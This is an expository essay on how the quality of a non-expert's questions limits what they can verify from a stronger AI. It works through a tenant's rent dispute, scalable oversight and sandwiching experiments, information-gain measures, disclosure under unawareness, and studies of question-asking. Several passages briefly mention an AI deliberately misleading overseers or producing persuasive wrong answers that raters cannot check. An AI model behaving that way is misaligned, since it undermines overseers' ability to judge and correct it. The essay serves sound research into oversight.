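# How the quality of a user's questions limits what they can verify from a stronger AI

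## Asking and checking when the AI knows more than the user

People now routinely ask questions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that know more about the subject than they do. The user has to notice what needs asking, put it into words, give the system the facts it needs, and then decide whether to believe the answer. Librarians and education researchers studied parts of this work long before chatbots existed. It is now also a concern in AI safety, because the people who train and supervise the most capable systems increasingly have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

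### A tenant and a chatbot

A tenant in England, for example, rents a flat from a private landlord under an agreement she signed in 2024. It contains a rent review clause, which allows the landlord to raise the rent. In April 2026 she and the landlord agreed by letter to a higher rent from 1 June, and she has paid it since. In the autumn she begins to wonder about the increase and opens a chatbot.

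The law changed between the letter and the first higher payment, when the Renters' Rights Act brought in new rules for private renting on 1 May 2026. The housing charity Shelter explains in *Rent increases for assured tenants* that rent review clauses "are not valid for private tenancies after 1 May 2026". A landlord must now use an official form, Form 4A, and give at least two months' notice. According to the UK government's guide for tenants, *Assured periodic tenancies*, an increase based on a rent review clause does not apply if it was due to start after 1 May. If the landlord gave notice on Form 4 before 1 May, the increase stands, even if the new rent starts later. So whether a tenant owes an increase announced in April and starting after 1 May depends on whether the landlord relied on the clause or used Form 4.

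The conversation with the chatbot can fail in three ways. First, the tenant may never ask the question that decides the matter. She assumes the issue is the size of the rent increase, so she asks whether 8 percent is too much for her part of Leeds. The chatbot compares local rents and adds that a tenant who thinks an increase exceeds the market rate can go to the First-tier Tribunal, which can settle what the rent should be. This is all true, but the chatbot doesn't address whether the increase took effect at all, because nothing she typed raised that question.

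She might also ask the question badly. "Is a rent review clause enforceable?" doesn't specify the country, what sort of occupier she is or, most importantly, whether her landlord used Form 4 to raise the rent. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own rules, as the government's parallel guide for landlords, also titled *Assured periodic tenancies*, warns. Different rules also apply to lodgers, students in halls and tenants of councils or housing associations, according to the government's *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants* (2026). If her landlord did use Form 4, the reply that such clauses lost their force on 1 May is accurate, but she will wrongly conclude that she doesn't owe the increase and stop paying it. She still owes it because it never depended on the clause.

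The last kind of failure can happen even when she asks well. Suppose the landlord relied on the clause, she gives all the dates, and the chatbot replies that the increase does not apply because it began after 1 May. A worse chatbot, or the same one on another day, might reply that the increase stands because the notice came before 1 May. The second reply is wrong for her because it applies a real rule, the one for Form 4, to a letter that was not a Form 4. Both replies mention the right Act and the right date, and both sound like a solicitor. To tell them apart, she needs to ask a further question, such as "does it matter how the landlord gave notice?", but a tenant who has never heard of Form 4 has no obvious way to think of it.

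### The basic terms

*Elicitation* means getting a system to state what it can by what one asks and tells it. The tenant who asks about market rents fails at elicitation because her question does not bring out the transitional rule, which the chatbot may well have had available. *Verification* means obtaining grounds for accepting or rejecting an answer that do not rest on trust in whoever gave it. The tenant with two plausible replies fails at verification. Even if she picks the right one because it sounded more confident, she has a true belief that she has not verified. In practice, one question can serve both purposes. Asking how the landlord's method of notice affects the case draws out more of what the chatbot can state and also tests its first reply.

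A *non-expert* is a person without training in the domain of the question, such as a heart surgeon asking about a tenancy dispute. A *stronger AI* is a system that answers questions in some domain better than the person using it can. The term compares one system with one person on one kind of question, so the system does not have to outperform every human in every domain.

By late 2026, a great many people have access to a stronger AI. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and says that everyone on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans will get it within days. Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) that a version for legal work had ranked first in an evaluation spanning 24 areas of law, though only corporate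 customers can request that version. But when Hong (2026) tested six leading models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard the group sets for its employees. These findings are compatible because whether an AI is stronger depends on who is asking and what they ask about. An Epoch researcher may know more than the model about Epoch's own work, but a tenant very probably knows less than it does about the transitional provisions of a housing act.

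### Why overseers of AI have the tenant's problem

The tenant can ring Shelter or Citizens Advice, where someone who knows housing law will ask about the form on her behalf. People who supervise AI systems often have the same difficulty checking an AI's answers, but with fewer sources of help. For example, an engineer approves an AI-written program that would take weeks to read, and a contractor who rates answers for an AI company has to choose the better of two essays on the same subject when both read well.

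*Scalable oversight* refers to methods people use to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at the task. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, such supervision has to supply labels that mark answers as good or bad, reward signals from which a model learns during training, or critiques that point out faults. The paper adds that these have to stay reliable even after models reach roughly human ability across a broad range of tasks.

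An overseer's mistakes can have wider effects than a tenant's. A tenant who believes a wrong reply loses some rent, but when a rater prefers one, that preference can go into training and teach the model to produce more wrong replies that persuade people who cannot check them. The overseer also cannot assume good faith. A housing chatbot has no evident interest in whether one tenant pays, but Bowman and colleagues want methods that would still work on a model that was deliberately misleading the people in charge of it. And if a system outperformed the best specialists, the overseer would have no one more expert to consult, whereas the tenant can call Shelter.

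The comparison is loose in one respect, because overseers have resources that a tenant lacks. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times, retrain the model, or have a team work on a single answer for a month. A limit that applies to one person in one chat therefore may not apply to overseers.

### Sandwiching

This problem is hard to study by experiment because if an AI knows more than everybody, nobody can grade the result. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this difficulty in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*.

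Cotra started with health advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The model had been trained on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed capable of giving a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit would. But GPT-3 mostly continued whatever text it received, often in the style of a random internet user, so the advice users could get from it was worse than the advice it could give. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice (elicitation), and how they could tell whether they had gotten it (verification). Developers have since trained chatbots to answer people instead of just continuing their text, which has made elicitation easier, but telling good advice from bad is still about as hard as it was.

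Cotra limited the proposal to "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic score. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that the best human players could not reliably recognise as good, but nobody needs to question it about them, because the result of the game shows whether it plays well. Advice about health or a lease has no such score, so someone has to judge the answer.

The proposal is to "sandwich" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. Researchers then look for a way to help the less capable group reach the judgements that the more capable group would have reached. Cotra gave three examples. People who cannot program would try to get short working functions from a coding model that are as good as those software engineers could get. People who know very little economics or physics would try to get long answers in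 those subjects that are as good as those specialists could get. People fluent in only one of English and French, perhaps with only a dictionary for the other, would try to get translations from a model that are as good as those bilinguals could get. Cotra guessed that a mixture of methods might help: models that explain technical terms or find and summarise papers, problems split up among many people, explanations in terms the overseers already understand, and better training for the overseers.

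Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design. The non-experts understand the task and try in good faith to get it right, but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. They may use the model however they like, but they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. They keep working until they are convinced that the model performs well. Experts then score the result against what a model under careful expert supervision would have done. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment. They hope to develop a method that works on the first attempt, without experts available.

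In the lease example, the experiment would give a group of tenants a chatbot and take away the government's guides and the number for Shelter. The tenants would question the chatbot until they were sure what they owed, and a housing solicitor would then mark their conclusions. Because the tenants decide when to stop, the experiment can identify people who are satisfied but mistaken, the case that should worry an overseer most. The design is limited because the solicitor has to know more than the chatbot, so every sandwiching experiment uses a system weaker than the ones that scalable oversight is ultimately for. This includes the first, which Bowman and colleagues ran with participants who could only converse with the model.

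### The argument

The lease example suggests a general argument, which runs as follows.

1. To accept an answer on good grounds, a person needs evidence for it beyond the fact that the AI gave it.
2. Much of that evidence comes to light only if someone asks for it.
3. What a person can ask depends on what that person already knows.
4. Therefore a non-expert's questions set an upper limit on what the non-expert can verify.

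Users get evidence either without asking or by asking questions. If they get little without asking, and their questions are limited by what they already know, then a more knowledgeable AI can tell them more without increasing what they can verify. This would be a problem for oversight, because AI systems improve faster than the people who question them.

The quality of a user's questions limits what they can verify, but that limit may be too high to matter. Its height depends on how much knowledge it takes to ask a useful question. The tenant doesn't need a law degree to ask about the form of the notice. She only needs to suspect that the way her landlord gave notice could matter, and she might learn that from a neighbour in half a minute. The limit is real but easy to raise if most decisive questions are like this one, and low and hard to raise if most of them take years of training to think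 of.

Problems other than poor questions could also hold a non-expert back. The tenant might ask exactly what a solicitor would ask and then fail to follow the reply, misjudge it, or be too tired to finish reading it. To test whether questions are the obstacle, researchers could give non-experts an expert's questions and change nothing else. If the argument is correct, the non-experts should become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they don't, something else is holding them back, probably how they judge what they read.

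Each step of this argument can be doubted. The demand for evidence may be too strict, because a user might do better to believe a system that is nearly always right than to test its answers with a layman's judgement. The claim that evidence appears only when someone asks for it looks weaker as chatbots improve, since a good one, told about the April letter, might mention Form 4 unprompted. Asking may also require less knowledge than it seems to, because a user who knows nothing about the subject could follow a fixed procedure, such as putting the same question in a dozen different ways and keeping only the answers that never change. Finally, the conclusion follows only if the non-expert has to do the asking, but a solicitor could do it instead, or a second AI whose job is to argue against the first.

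## What makes a question useful for checking an answer

Suppose the tenant has received the wrong reply, which says that the increase stands because the notice came before 1 May. She can ask the chatbot a follow-up question before she decides whether to keep paying. Some questions would probably expose the mistake, while others would make her more confident in it.

### Four qualities of a question

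The tenant's question about whether 8 percent is too much for Leeds is clear and neutral, but it is irrelevant to whether the increase took effect. The question "Is a rent review clause enforceable?" addresses that issue but omits facts the answer depends on.

Even if a tenant supplies the dates, her question can still assume the point in doubt. "My landlord gave me proper notice in April, so I have to pay, don't I?" assumes that the letter was proper notice. If the chatbot accepts that assumption, it will answer yes, and she will learn only what follows from it.

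A *discriminating question* is one whose reply is likely to differ depending on whether the answer being checked is right or wrong. "Are you sure?" barely discriminates, even though it concerns the right matter, assumes nothing, and follows messages that contain the facts. A chatbot that has confused the rule for clauses with the rule for Form 4 will probably sound as sure as one that hasn't. "Which form did my landlord have to use in April, and does an ordinary letter count?" discriminates much better. A chatbot that has the rules available will probably name Form 4 and say that an ordinary letter is not that form, which contradicts the wrong answer and fits the correct one.

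Whether a question separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the kind of mistake. Asking when the new rules began would expose a chatbot whose training data predates the Renters' Rights Act. It would not help this tenant, because the right and wrong replies both give the correct date. To choose a useful question, she needs some idea of how the answer might be wrong.

Asking a relevant question, giving enough facts and framing it openly mostly help a user get a good answer. To check an answer, the user also needs a question that would draw a different reply if the answer were wrong than if it were right. Users can easily miss that a question like "Are you sure?" doesn't do this, because the reply feels like a second opinion.

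### Measuring what a reply is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how much one question discriminates compared with another. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, used it to score questions that people asked in a game. They start from Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after hearing a reply:

P(h | d, x) = P(d | h, x) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′, x) P(h′)

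Here x is the question, d is the reply, and h is one of the possibilities the asker is considering, such as "the answer is right". P(h) is the probability the asker gave h before the reply. P(d | h, x) is the probability of getting reply d to question x if h is true. The sum in the denominator runs over every possibility h′ the asker is considering and equals the overall probability of that reply. The left side is the probability the asker should give h after the reply.

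Suppose an AI is right 75 percent of the time on questions like the tenant's, and it answers "Are you sure?" with reassurance in 95 percent of cases when it is right and 90 percent when it is wrong. The chance that it is right and reassures her is 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.7125. The chance that it is wrong and reassures her anyway is 0.90 × 0.25, or 0.225. Under the rule, we divide 0.7125 by the sum of the two, 0.9375, and get 0.76, so the reassurance raises her confidence in the answer from 75 percent to 76 percent.

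Now suppose she asks a question that a right answer survives 95 percent of the time and a wrong one only 30 percent. If the answer survives, her confidence in it should rise to about 90 percent. To get that far by asking "Are you sure?", she would need about 21 reassuring replies in a row. Even that assumes the replies are independent, which isn't true within a single chat.

She has to choose her question before she knows the reply, so a score for the question has to average over the replies she might get. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h), where the sum again runs over the possibilities on her list. Its unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when she is certain and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely, and at 75 percent against 25 it is 0.811 bits. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy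 afterwards:

EIG(x) = H(before) − Σ P(d | x) H(after d)

P(d | x) is the overall probability of reply d, which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, and H(after d) is her remaining uncertainty once she has heard that reply. "Are you sure?" leaves her with an average uncertainty of 0.806 bits, a gain of about 0.005 bits. The discriminating question lowers the average to 0.500 bits, a gain of about 0.31 bits, or roughly 60 times as much.

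| | "Are you sure?" | Discriminating question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer survives | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answer survives | 90% | 30% |
| Belief if the answer survives | 76% | 90% |
| Belief if it does not | 60% | 18% |
| Expected information gain | 0.005 bits | 0.31 bits |
| How often she then judges the answer correctly | 75% | 89% |

The last row assumes that she accepts the answer whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. Asking "Are you sure?" then doesn't help her, because even if the chatbot wavers, her belief that the answer is right drops only to 60 percent and she still accepts it. The discriminating question can change her decision, and it raises the share of cases she judges correctly from 75 to 89 percent.

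A question can be informative without being useful for a decision. Rothe and colleagues give the example of asking whether a mushroom is poisonous, which is useful to someone who might eat it and trivia to someone who never would. If both people are equally uncertain, the question has the same expected information gain for each, because that measure captures how well a question distinguishes among the possibilities a person is considering, not whether those possibilities matter.

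The example also overstates what the tenant can learn, because it assumes that she recognises every answer that fails. If she missed half of the failures, she should be only 82 percent confident in a surviving answer, and the question would provide 0.13 bits of information instead of 0.31. She would also have to estimate the survival rates herself, which requires some idea of how an AI would reply if it were wrong, except in certain randomised checks where there is a proven upper limit on how often a wrong claim can pass.

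### Possibilities missing from the list

Both formulas sum over the possibilities the asker has listed, so a possibility the asker has never thought of contributes nothing to the value of any question.

The tenant's list might have two entries: the increase is in line with local rents and she owes it, or it is too high and she can challenge it. She has no reason to expect the reply about forms to differ between the two, so given her beliefs, the question about Form 4 is worth zero bits. A solicitor who thinks it equally likely that the landlord relied on the clause or used Form 4 would get a full bit from settling which it was. Both values are correct because the calculation takes each person's beliefs as given.

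An incomplete list of possibilities can also make good information misleading, because Bayes' rule divides all of a person's belief among the possibilities on the list. When the chatbot truthfully reports that 8 percent is normal for Leeds, the tenant rules out "too high", and the probability she had given it moves to "I owe the increase". If the landlord relied on the clause, she doesn't owe it, and she has become more certain of something false even though her question was sensible, the reply was true and she updated correctly.

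She could add an entry for "something I haven't thought of", which would keep her from becoming certain too quickly. But she couldn't use it to choose a question, because she doesn't know which replies it would make likely. To do better, she has to notice what kind of thing is missing, which depends on what she already knows about the subject.

### Inventing questions and choosing among them

Even people with a complete list of the possibilities may not find the best question. Rothe and colleagues tested this using a version of Battleship. Three ships, each one tile wide and two to four tiles long, were hidden on a grid of 36 tiles, which allows about 1.6 million layouts. The players learned the rules, passed a quiz on them and played several ordinary rounds, so they knew what kinds of layouts were possible.

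In the first experiment, 40 people looked at 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. Each question had to have a single word, number or coordinate as its answer, and people could not combine two questions into one. The researchers turned 605 of the 720 questions into small programs that could compute the answer for any layout, which let them calculate the expected information gain of each of those questions.

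People asked varied questions and adapted them to the board. Questions about larger features, such as a ship's length, gave 1.26 bits of information on average, compared with 0.75 for questions about a single tile. But on all 18 boards, most questions were much less informative than the best ones that anyone asked. The correlation between how informative a question was and how many people asked it was only 0.16. Nearly half of the questions were about the size of ships. A much better question was where a ship's top left tile was, since the answer gives the ship's location and can also reveal its length and direction. On one board, four players asked this about the purple ship, a question the researchers had not considered.

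In a second experiment, 45 people ranked questions instead of inventing them. For each board, they ranked six questions from the first experiment, and their rankings closely followed expected information gain, with a correlation of 0.89. For the same questions, the correlation with how often the original players had asked them was about zero. In a third experiment, 41 people received the answer to their top-ranked question and earned money for filling in the board correctly, and the correlation with expected information gain was 0.87. In both experiments, most people's rankings fitted even better with a measure of how many tiles the answer would help them fill in, so they were judging relevance to the task as well as information.

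Rothe and colleagues doubt that laziness explains the first result, since the incentives in the first two experiments were nearly the same and unmotivated people would have ranked badly too. They suggest that inventing a question means searching through endless possibilities, and that people stop at one that seems good enough.

This result is partly encouraging for the tenant, who may never think of the question about Form 4 but might pick it out if someone showed it to her. It also complicates the claim that a person's knowledge limits what they can ask, because most of the players missed the best questions even though they knew everything relevant about the game except the layout.

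Judging questions is easier in the game than in a conversation with a stronger AI, however. The imagined respondent always told the truth, so players never had to consider how a mistaken one would reply. They could also work out what each possible answer would rule out. A tenant choosing among six questions about her rent, by contrast, might pass over the one about the form because it looks like paperwork. The researchers had also chosen the six questions to differ widely in quality. On the one board where players had produced no very good question, the six were closer in quality, so the correlation nearly disappeared.

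In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), a language model rather than a person proposes questions for the game Battleship, and a program selects the one with the highest expected information gain. This works because the game's rules define every possible layout, but there is no such list of the ways legal advice can be wrong.

### When silence counts as evidence

The tenant would need good questions less if whoever was trying to convince her had to reveal the important facts anyway. Economists have found conditions under which this happens. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a single seller who has boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples and knows how many are in each. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller can't get away with a false label, but can use a vague one or none.

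Suppose the box is labelled "at least six apples". A sceptical buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label contains no apples. If buyers think this way, the seller does best by stating the true number. Buyers therefore learn the true number without asking, by assuming the worst that is consistent with what the seller has said.

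In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom noted that this requires a buyer who can detect withholding, as if the buyer could check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In that case there is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, in which the salesman reports the most favourable facts and omits the rest. Many people likewise take in only a few points from a long AI answer. If a persuasive speaker chooses three reasons for someone who will look at only three, that person can infer that the omitted reasons are no stronger, but not what they are.

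This kind of scepticism would help the tenant against her landlord, provided she knew about Form 4. She wouldn't need a clever question. If she asked why she owed the increase and he pointed to the April letter, she could infer that he had no completed Form 4, because he would have produced it.

The argument applies less well to a chatbot. It assumes a speaker who knows the facts and gains from being believed, but a chatbot that has confused two rules is not holding anything back. If it doesn't mention Form 4, the form could be irrelevant, or the chatbot could have overlooked it. The argument applies better to an AI that is trying to win approval or mislead its overseers, which is the case that Bowman and colleagues want oversight methods to withstand. Even then, the overseer has to be able to check whatever the AI discloses.

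### Listeners who don't know what is missing

Listeners can treat silence as bad news only about things they have in mind. Buyers know that a box contains some number of apples, so they notice when the seller doesn't state it. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, show that full disclosure can fail when the buyer is *unaware* of some aspect of quality, meaning that the buyer doesn't have it in mind at all, rather than being uncertain about it.

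An earlier version, *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games* (2011), gives an example of a product whose basic quality is either high or low. The product may also have a second feature that makes a high-quality product better and a low-quality product worse. The buyer is unaware of this feature and evaluates every product as if it were absent. The seller can prove any true claim about the basic quality or the second feature, but proving a claim about the second feature makes the buyer aware that it exists.

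If the buyer knew about both aspects, the seller would disclose everything, as with the apples. If the buyer is unaware of the feature, a seller whose high-quality product has it will mention it, since the buyer will then want more. A seller whose low-quality product has it gains by not mentioning it. The buyer still learns that basic quality is low, because scepticism works for that aspect, but buys more than a fully informed buyer would. This buyer sees no sign of concealment, because the seller gave a clear and true answer about the only aspect the buyer knew about.

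The tenant who has never heard of Form 4 is in the same position. Her landlord shows her a signed letter with a date before 1 May, and nothing seems to her to be missing because she assumes a letter is enough to raise the rent. A landlord who has only the letter benefits from not mentioning forms, and being suspicious about the size of the increase won't lead her to ask about them. Telling her to be more sceptical would not help much unless she was also told what to be sceptical about.

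Unaware people can also make speakers less forthcoming towards everyone else. In a 2014 model by Li, Peitz and Zhao, a monopolist faces some consumers who are aware of a product characteristic and some who are not. The larger the unaware share, the less likely the firm is to disclose. It discloses more if it can target the information, because it can then inform the aware consumers without alerting the others. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so it can produce this pattern even if nobody intends to hide anything. For example, a tenant who doesn't ask about Form 4 never sees the reply a solicitor gets by asking about it.

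Better-informed parties sometimes have reason to raise a new possibility. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who hires a supplier but is unaware of some of the supplier's possible cost levels. Some suppliers gain by making the buyer aware of more cost levels before the buyer offers terms. The buyer should then also consider why the supplier spoke up and what that implies about the supplier's own costs. Similarly, a landlord who had used a Form 4 and wanted to end an argument about the rent might tell the tenant about it.

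The experimental evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) had people play sellers and buyers of a good with two aspects of quality. Some buyers were aware of both aspects, and others were unaware of the second. As the theory predicts, information came out fully in the first group but not in the second. On closer analysis, however, the second group's result came from buyers who became confused when sellers naively mentioned the unfamiliar aspect, rather than from sellers' strategic silence. Similarly, a chatbot that mentions Form 4 unprompted alerts the tenant to a possibility she was unaware of, but she still has to work out what it means for a letter she has already signed.

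## Knowing enough to notice what to ask

The tenant could settle her case with a short question, but she doesn't ask it because she has never heard of Form 4. Philosophers have long argued about whether people can look for something they know nothing about. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how much people need to know before they start asking questions.

### Meno's puzzle

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes that he and Meno look for the answer together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he has no idea what it is, which of the things he doesn't know he will search for, and how, if he comes across it, he will recognize it as the thing he didn't know. Ebrey (2014) points out that Meno is asking about virtue in particular, though his worries extend well beyond it. Socrates restates the objection as a dilemma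 in which people can't search for what they know, because they don't need to, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to search for.

The dilemma is about searching for an answer, which for someone questioning an AI means eliciting it. Meno's last question is about recognising the answer, which is closer to verifying it. For example, a tenant who gets two plausible replies from an AI, one of them right, has found the answer but can't tell which reply it is.

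The dilemma is much weaker once we allow for partial knowledge. The tenant doesn't know whether she owes the increase, but she knows what rent is, what her agreement says and what her landlord sent her, which is enough to describe what she wants to find out. In *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, Willard-Kyle tries to specify how much a person should know before inquiring. A growing number of philosophers hold that people should inquire into a question only if they don't already know the answer. Willard-Kyle accepts this and adds that they should know that the question has a true answer. For example, a detective shouldn't wonder who committed the murder without enough evidence to know that there was one.

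On one standard account, a question divides up the possibilities. "Who among the Three Stooges was at the party?" allows eight complete answers, from none of them to all three. "There was no party" rejects something the question takes for granted, so it is not one of the eight. A question with a false assumption, such as "Why does the sun set in the east?", has no true answer of the kind it asks for, and Willard-Kyle calls it defective.

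The tenant's question "From what date do I owe the higher rent?" is defective if her landlord relied on the clause, because then she doesn't owe it from any date. But she can instead ask "Do I owe the higher rent?", which has a true answer either way. This takes no legal training, so most non-experts can meet Willard-Kyle's requirement. It is much weaker than the requirement in what Willard-Kyle calls a "heavyweight" reading of Plato, that people already know the answer, or at least the nature of the thing they are asking about.

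The requirement also concerns which questions people ought to ask, not which ones they can ask. People often ask defective questions and learn something from the correction. Van der Meij (1994) writes in *Student Questioning* that a cooperative respondent addresses the false assumption instead of answering as if it were true, though computer systems of the time had trouble doing so. A question can also meet Willard-Kyle's standard without occurring to anyone. The tenant could properly ask which form her landlord had to use. Philosophy doesn't establish how much she would need to know to think of that question, so we have to look at experiments.

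### Learning a text editor

At a research seminar on computer techniques meant for beginners, the beginners asked few questions, while the more expert programmers had many and eventually dominated the discussion. Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, proposed that people ask the most questions when the material is somewhat beyond what they know, because novices lack the framework to form questions about advanced material and experts have no gaps to fill when the material is elementary.

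To test this, they recruited 60 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, who knew nothing about computers or text editors, and divided them into four groups of 15. Two groups received 25 to 50 minutes of training on a simple editor called ED. They learned to print, delete and add lines of text, then corrected mistakes in three documents. Everyone corrected at least one without help. The other two groups had no training.

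Everyone then read a manual for a different editor, NED, on 30 cards with one or two sentences each. They said aloud every question that came to mind, and the experimenter never answered. One trained group and one untrained group read an easy manual, which taught five commands in everyday language and started with concrete examples. The other two groups read a hard manual for experienced readers, which taught seven commands and three special characters and started with abstract explanations.

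Because some people talk more than others, Miyake and Norman also had everyone read a deliberately obscure explanation of Owari, an African board game, and used the number of questions each person asked about it to adjust the later question counts.

| Average per person | Easy manual, novices | Easy manual, trained | Hard manual, novices | Hard manual, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.9 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
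| Concepts asked about | 15.1 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| Questions that guessed at an answer | 7.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| All questions, adjusted for talkativeness | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Novices asked about three times as many questions as trained learners when using the easy manual, but fewer when using the hard one. Miyake and Norman concluded that knowing too little hinders asking questions as much as knowing too much.

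The counts don't fully support that conclusion. Most of the crossover comes from the trained learners with the easy manual, who had little left to ask. With the hard manual, the two groups differed by only about three questions, while the standard deviation within each group was about ten. With 15 people per group, a gap that small could easily be chance, and it is statistically significant only in the adjusted scores. The novices with the hard manual also happened to ask the most questions about Owari, so the adjustment lowered their score more than any other group's.

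These novices asked 16 questions each over 30 cards and turned back to earlier cards about twice as often as novices with the easy manual, so they were evidently trying to understand. Miyake and Norman counted the questions without judging whether an answer would have helped, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the questions were any good.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the same pattern. Van der Meij reports that in nine out of ten studies, people with less knowledge asked more questions, and regrets that others still cite the original hypothesis widely. The number of questions people ask can also be a misleading measure of what they need to know. In a classroom experiment that van der Meij ran with two students, pupils received exercises of a kind they had solved almost perfectly three days earlier, yet they made nearly twice as many apparent requests for information as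 usual.

Knowledge may change the kind of questions people ask more than the number. In *Question Asking During Procedural Learning*, Robertson and Swartz recorded 166 questions from six students learning to use a spreadsheet program. At first, the students mostly asked about what had just happened, such as "Where did that go?" By the last of four rounds, they more often asked what would happen if they did something, such as whether pressing the delete key would remove an entry. These later questions are closer to tests because they contain a guess that trying it in the program can prove wrong. Six students are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests how learners could ask fewer but better questions as they improve.

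The short training in Miyake and Norman's experiment is encouraging for the tenant. If less than an hour with a simpler editor is enough to change what people ask about a harder one, a little background knowledge may help a lot. But their training covered the same kind of task as the manual, and a tenant would need to know which part of housing law to study.

### What students ask a tutor

Unlike Miyake and Norman's participants, who spoke to someone who never replied, the students in Graesser and Person's *Question Asking During Tutoring* (1994) could get answers. The researchers transcribed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates on a research methods course at Memphis State University, and 22 sessions with 13 seventh graders who were having trouble with algebra. On average, a student asked 26.5 questions an hour. Earlier studies had found that a whole class asked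 about three questions an hour, or 0.11 per student, so a tutored student asked about 240 times as many.

Much of this ratio arises because a tutored student doesn't share the teacher. One tutored student asked about nine times as many questions as an entire class, and the rest of the ratio comes from dividing the class's questions among roughly 27 students. Graesser and Person also recorded 12 hours of lectures in the research methods course and counted 0.17 questions per student per hour, which makes the ratio for those undergraduates about 125 to 1.

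Silence in a lecture doesn't mean students have nothing to ask, since the same undergraduates asked a question about every three minutes when alone with a tutor. Graesser and Person think many students keep quiet in class because they fear looking ignorant in front of others. A chatbot removes most of that embarrassment and is always available, but it doesn't remove another obstacle they describe, students' trouble noticing gaps in their own knowledge.

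Graesser and Person studied quality by sorting the questions into 18 categories according to the information each one sought. Shallow questions, such as "Is the answer 5?" or "Who ran this experiment?", need only a word or phrase in reply. Deep questions, such as "How did this experiment fail?" or "Why isn't there an interaction?", ask about causes, consequences, goals, methods, what makes an action possible, or why something expected didn't happen. Requests for definitions, examples and comparisons need longer answers, but Graesser and Person don't count them as deep.

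By this measure, 22 percent of the undergraduates' questions were deep, compared with 39 percent of the seventh graders'. The seventh graders were struggling 12-year-olds and probably not the more sophisticated group. Most of their deep questions were about how to carry out a procedure, and a complete beginner can ask "How do you do this one?" The scheme classifies questions by the type of reasoning an answer calls for, which does not always reflect what the asker knows.

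Graesser and Person had exam scores only for the undergraduates. In the first half of the course, those who asked more questions had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.56. In the second half, the number of questions was barely related to scores. Students who asked a larger share of deep questions tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.36 in the first half and 0.47 in the second, though only the second is significant on a strict test. A correlation of 0.47 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in exam scores, so plenty of good students asked shallow questions. Students may have asked deep questions because they knew more, or learned more by asking them. The tutors covered different topics in each half, so the change over the course may have nothing to do with practice at asking questions.

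Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, analysed what appear to be the same 44 sessions to see what a tutor could learn about a student from the conversation. They describe question quality as "only a marginal indicator of student understanding". The share of deep questions did correlate with exam scores (0.44), but students asked so few of them that a tutor had little to go on. Students' answers were more informative. The larger the share that were wrong, vague or missing, the lower the exam score (−0.52). Because the two papers appear to share their data, they aren't independent evidence, and they differ more in emphasis than in findings.

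Students' own reports of their understanding were the least reliable guide. When tutors asked "Do you understand?", students said yes 57 percent of the time, said no 7 percent of the time, and otherwise gave no clear answer. Students who more often said no had higher exam scores. Person and colleagues suggest that the better students were better at noticing what they didn't understand. Sandwiching experiments could face the same problem, because someone who has missed the important gap may be the first to feel convinced.

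Unlike a person checking an AI, these students had little reason to doubt their tutors, who had earned top grades in the subject. In more than half of their questions, the students asked the tutor to confirm something they already believed, as in "Doesn't a factorial design have two independent variables?" Only about 2 percent of the questions tested what the tutor knew. The sessions are therefore better evidence of how people get explanations than of how they check them.

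### Questions from a menu

If non-experts have trouble thinking of questions, a program could offer them some. Langston and Graesser (1992) tested such a program in *Question Asking During Learning with a Point and Query Interface*. It taught people about woodwind instruments. The user clicked on a word or part of a picture and chose from a short menu of questions, such as "What does X mean?" or "How does X affect sound?" The answer appeared within two seconds. The program had ten general types of question, and the menu showed only those that had an informative answer for the selected item.

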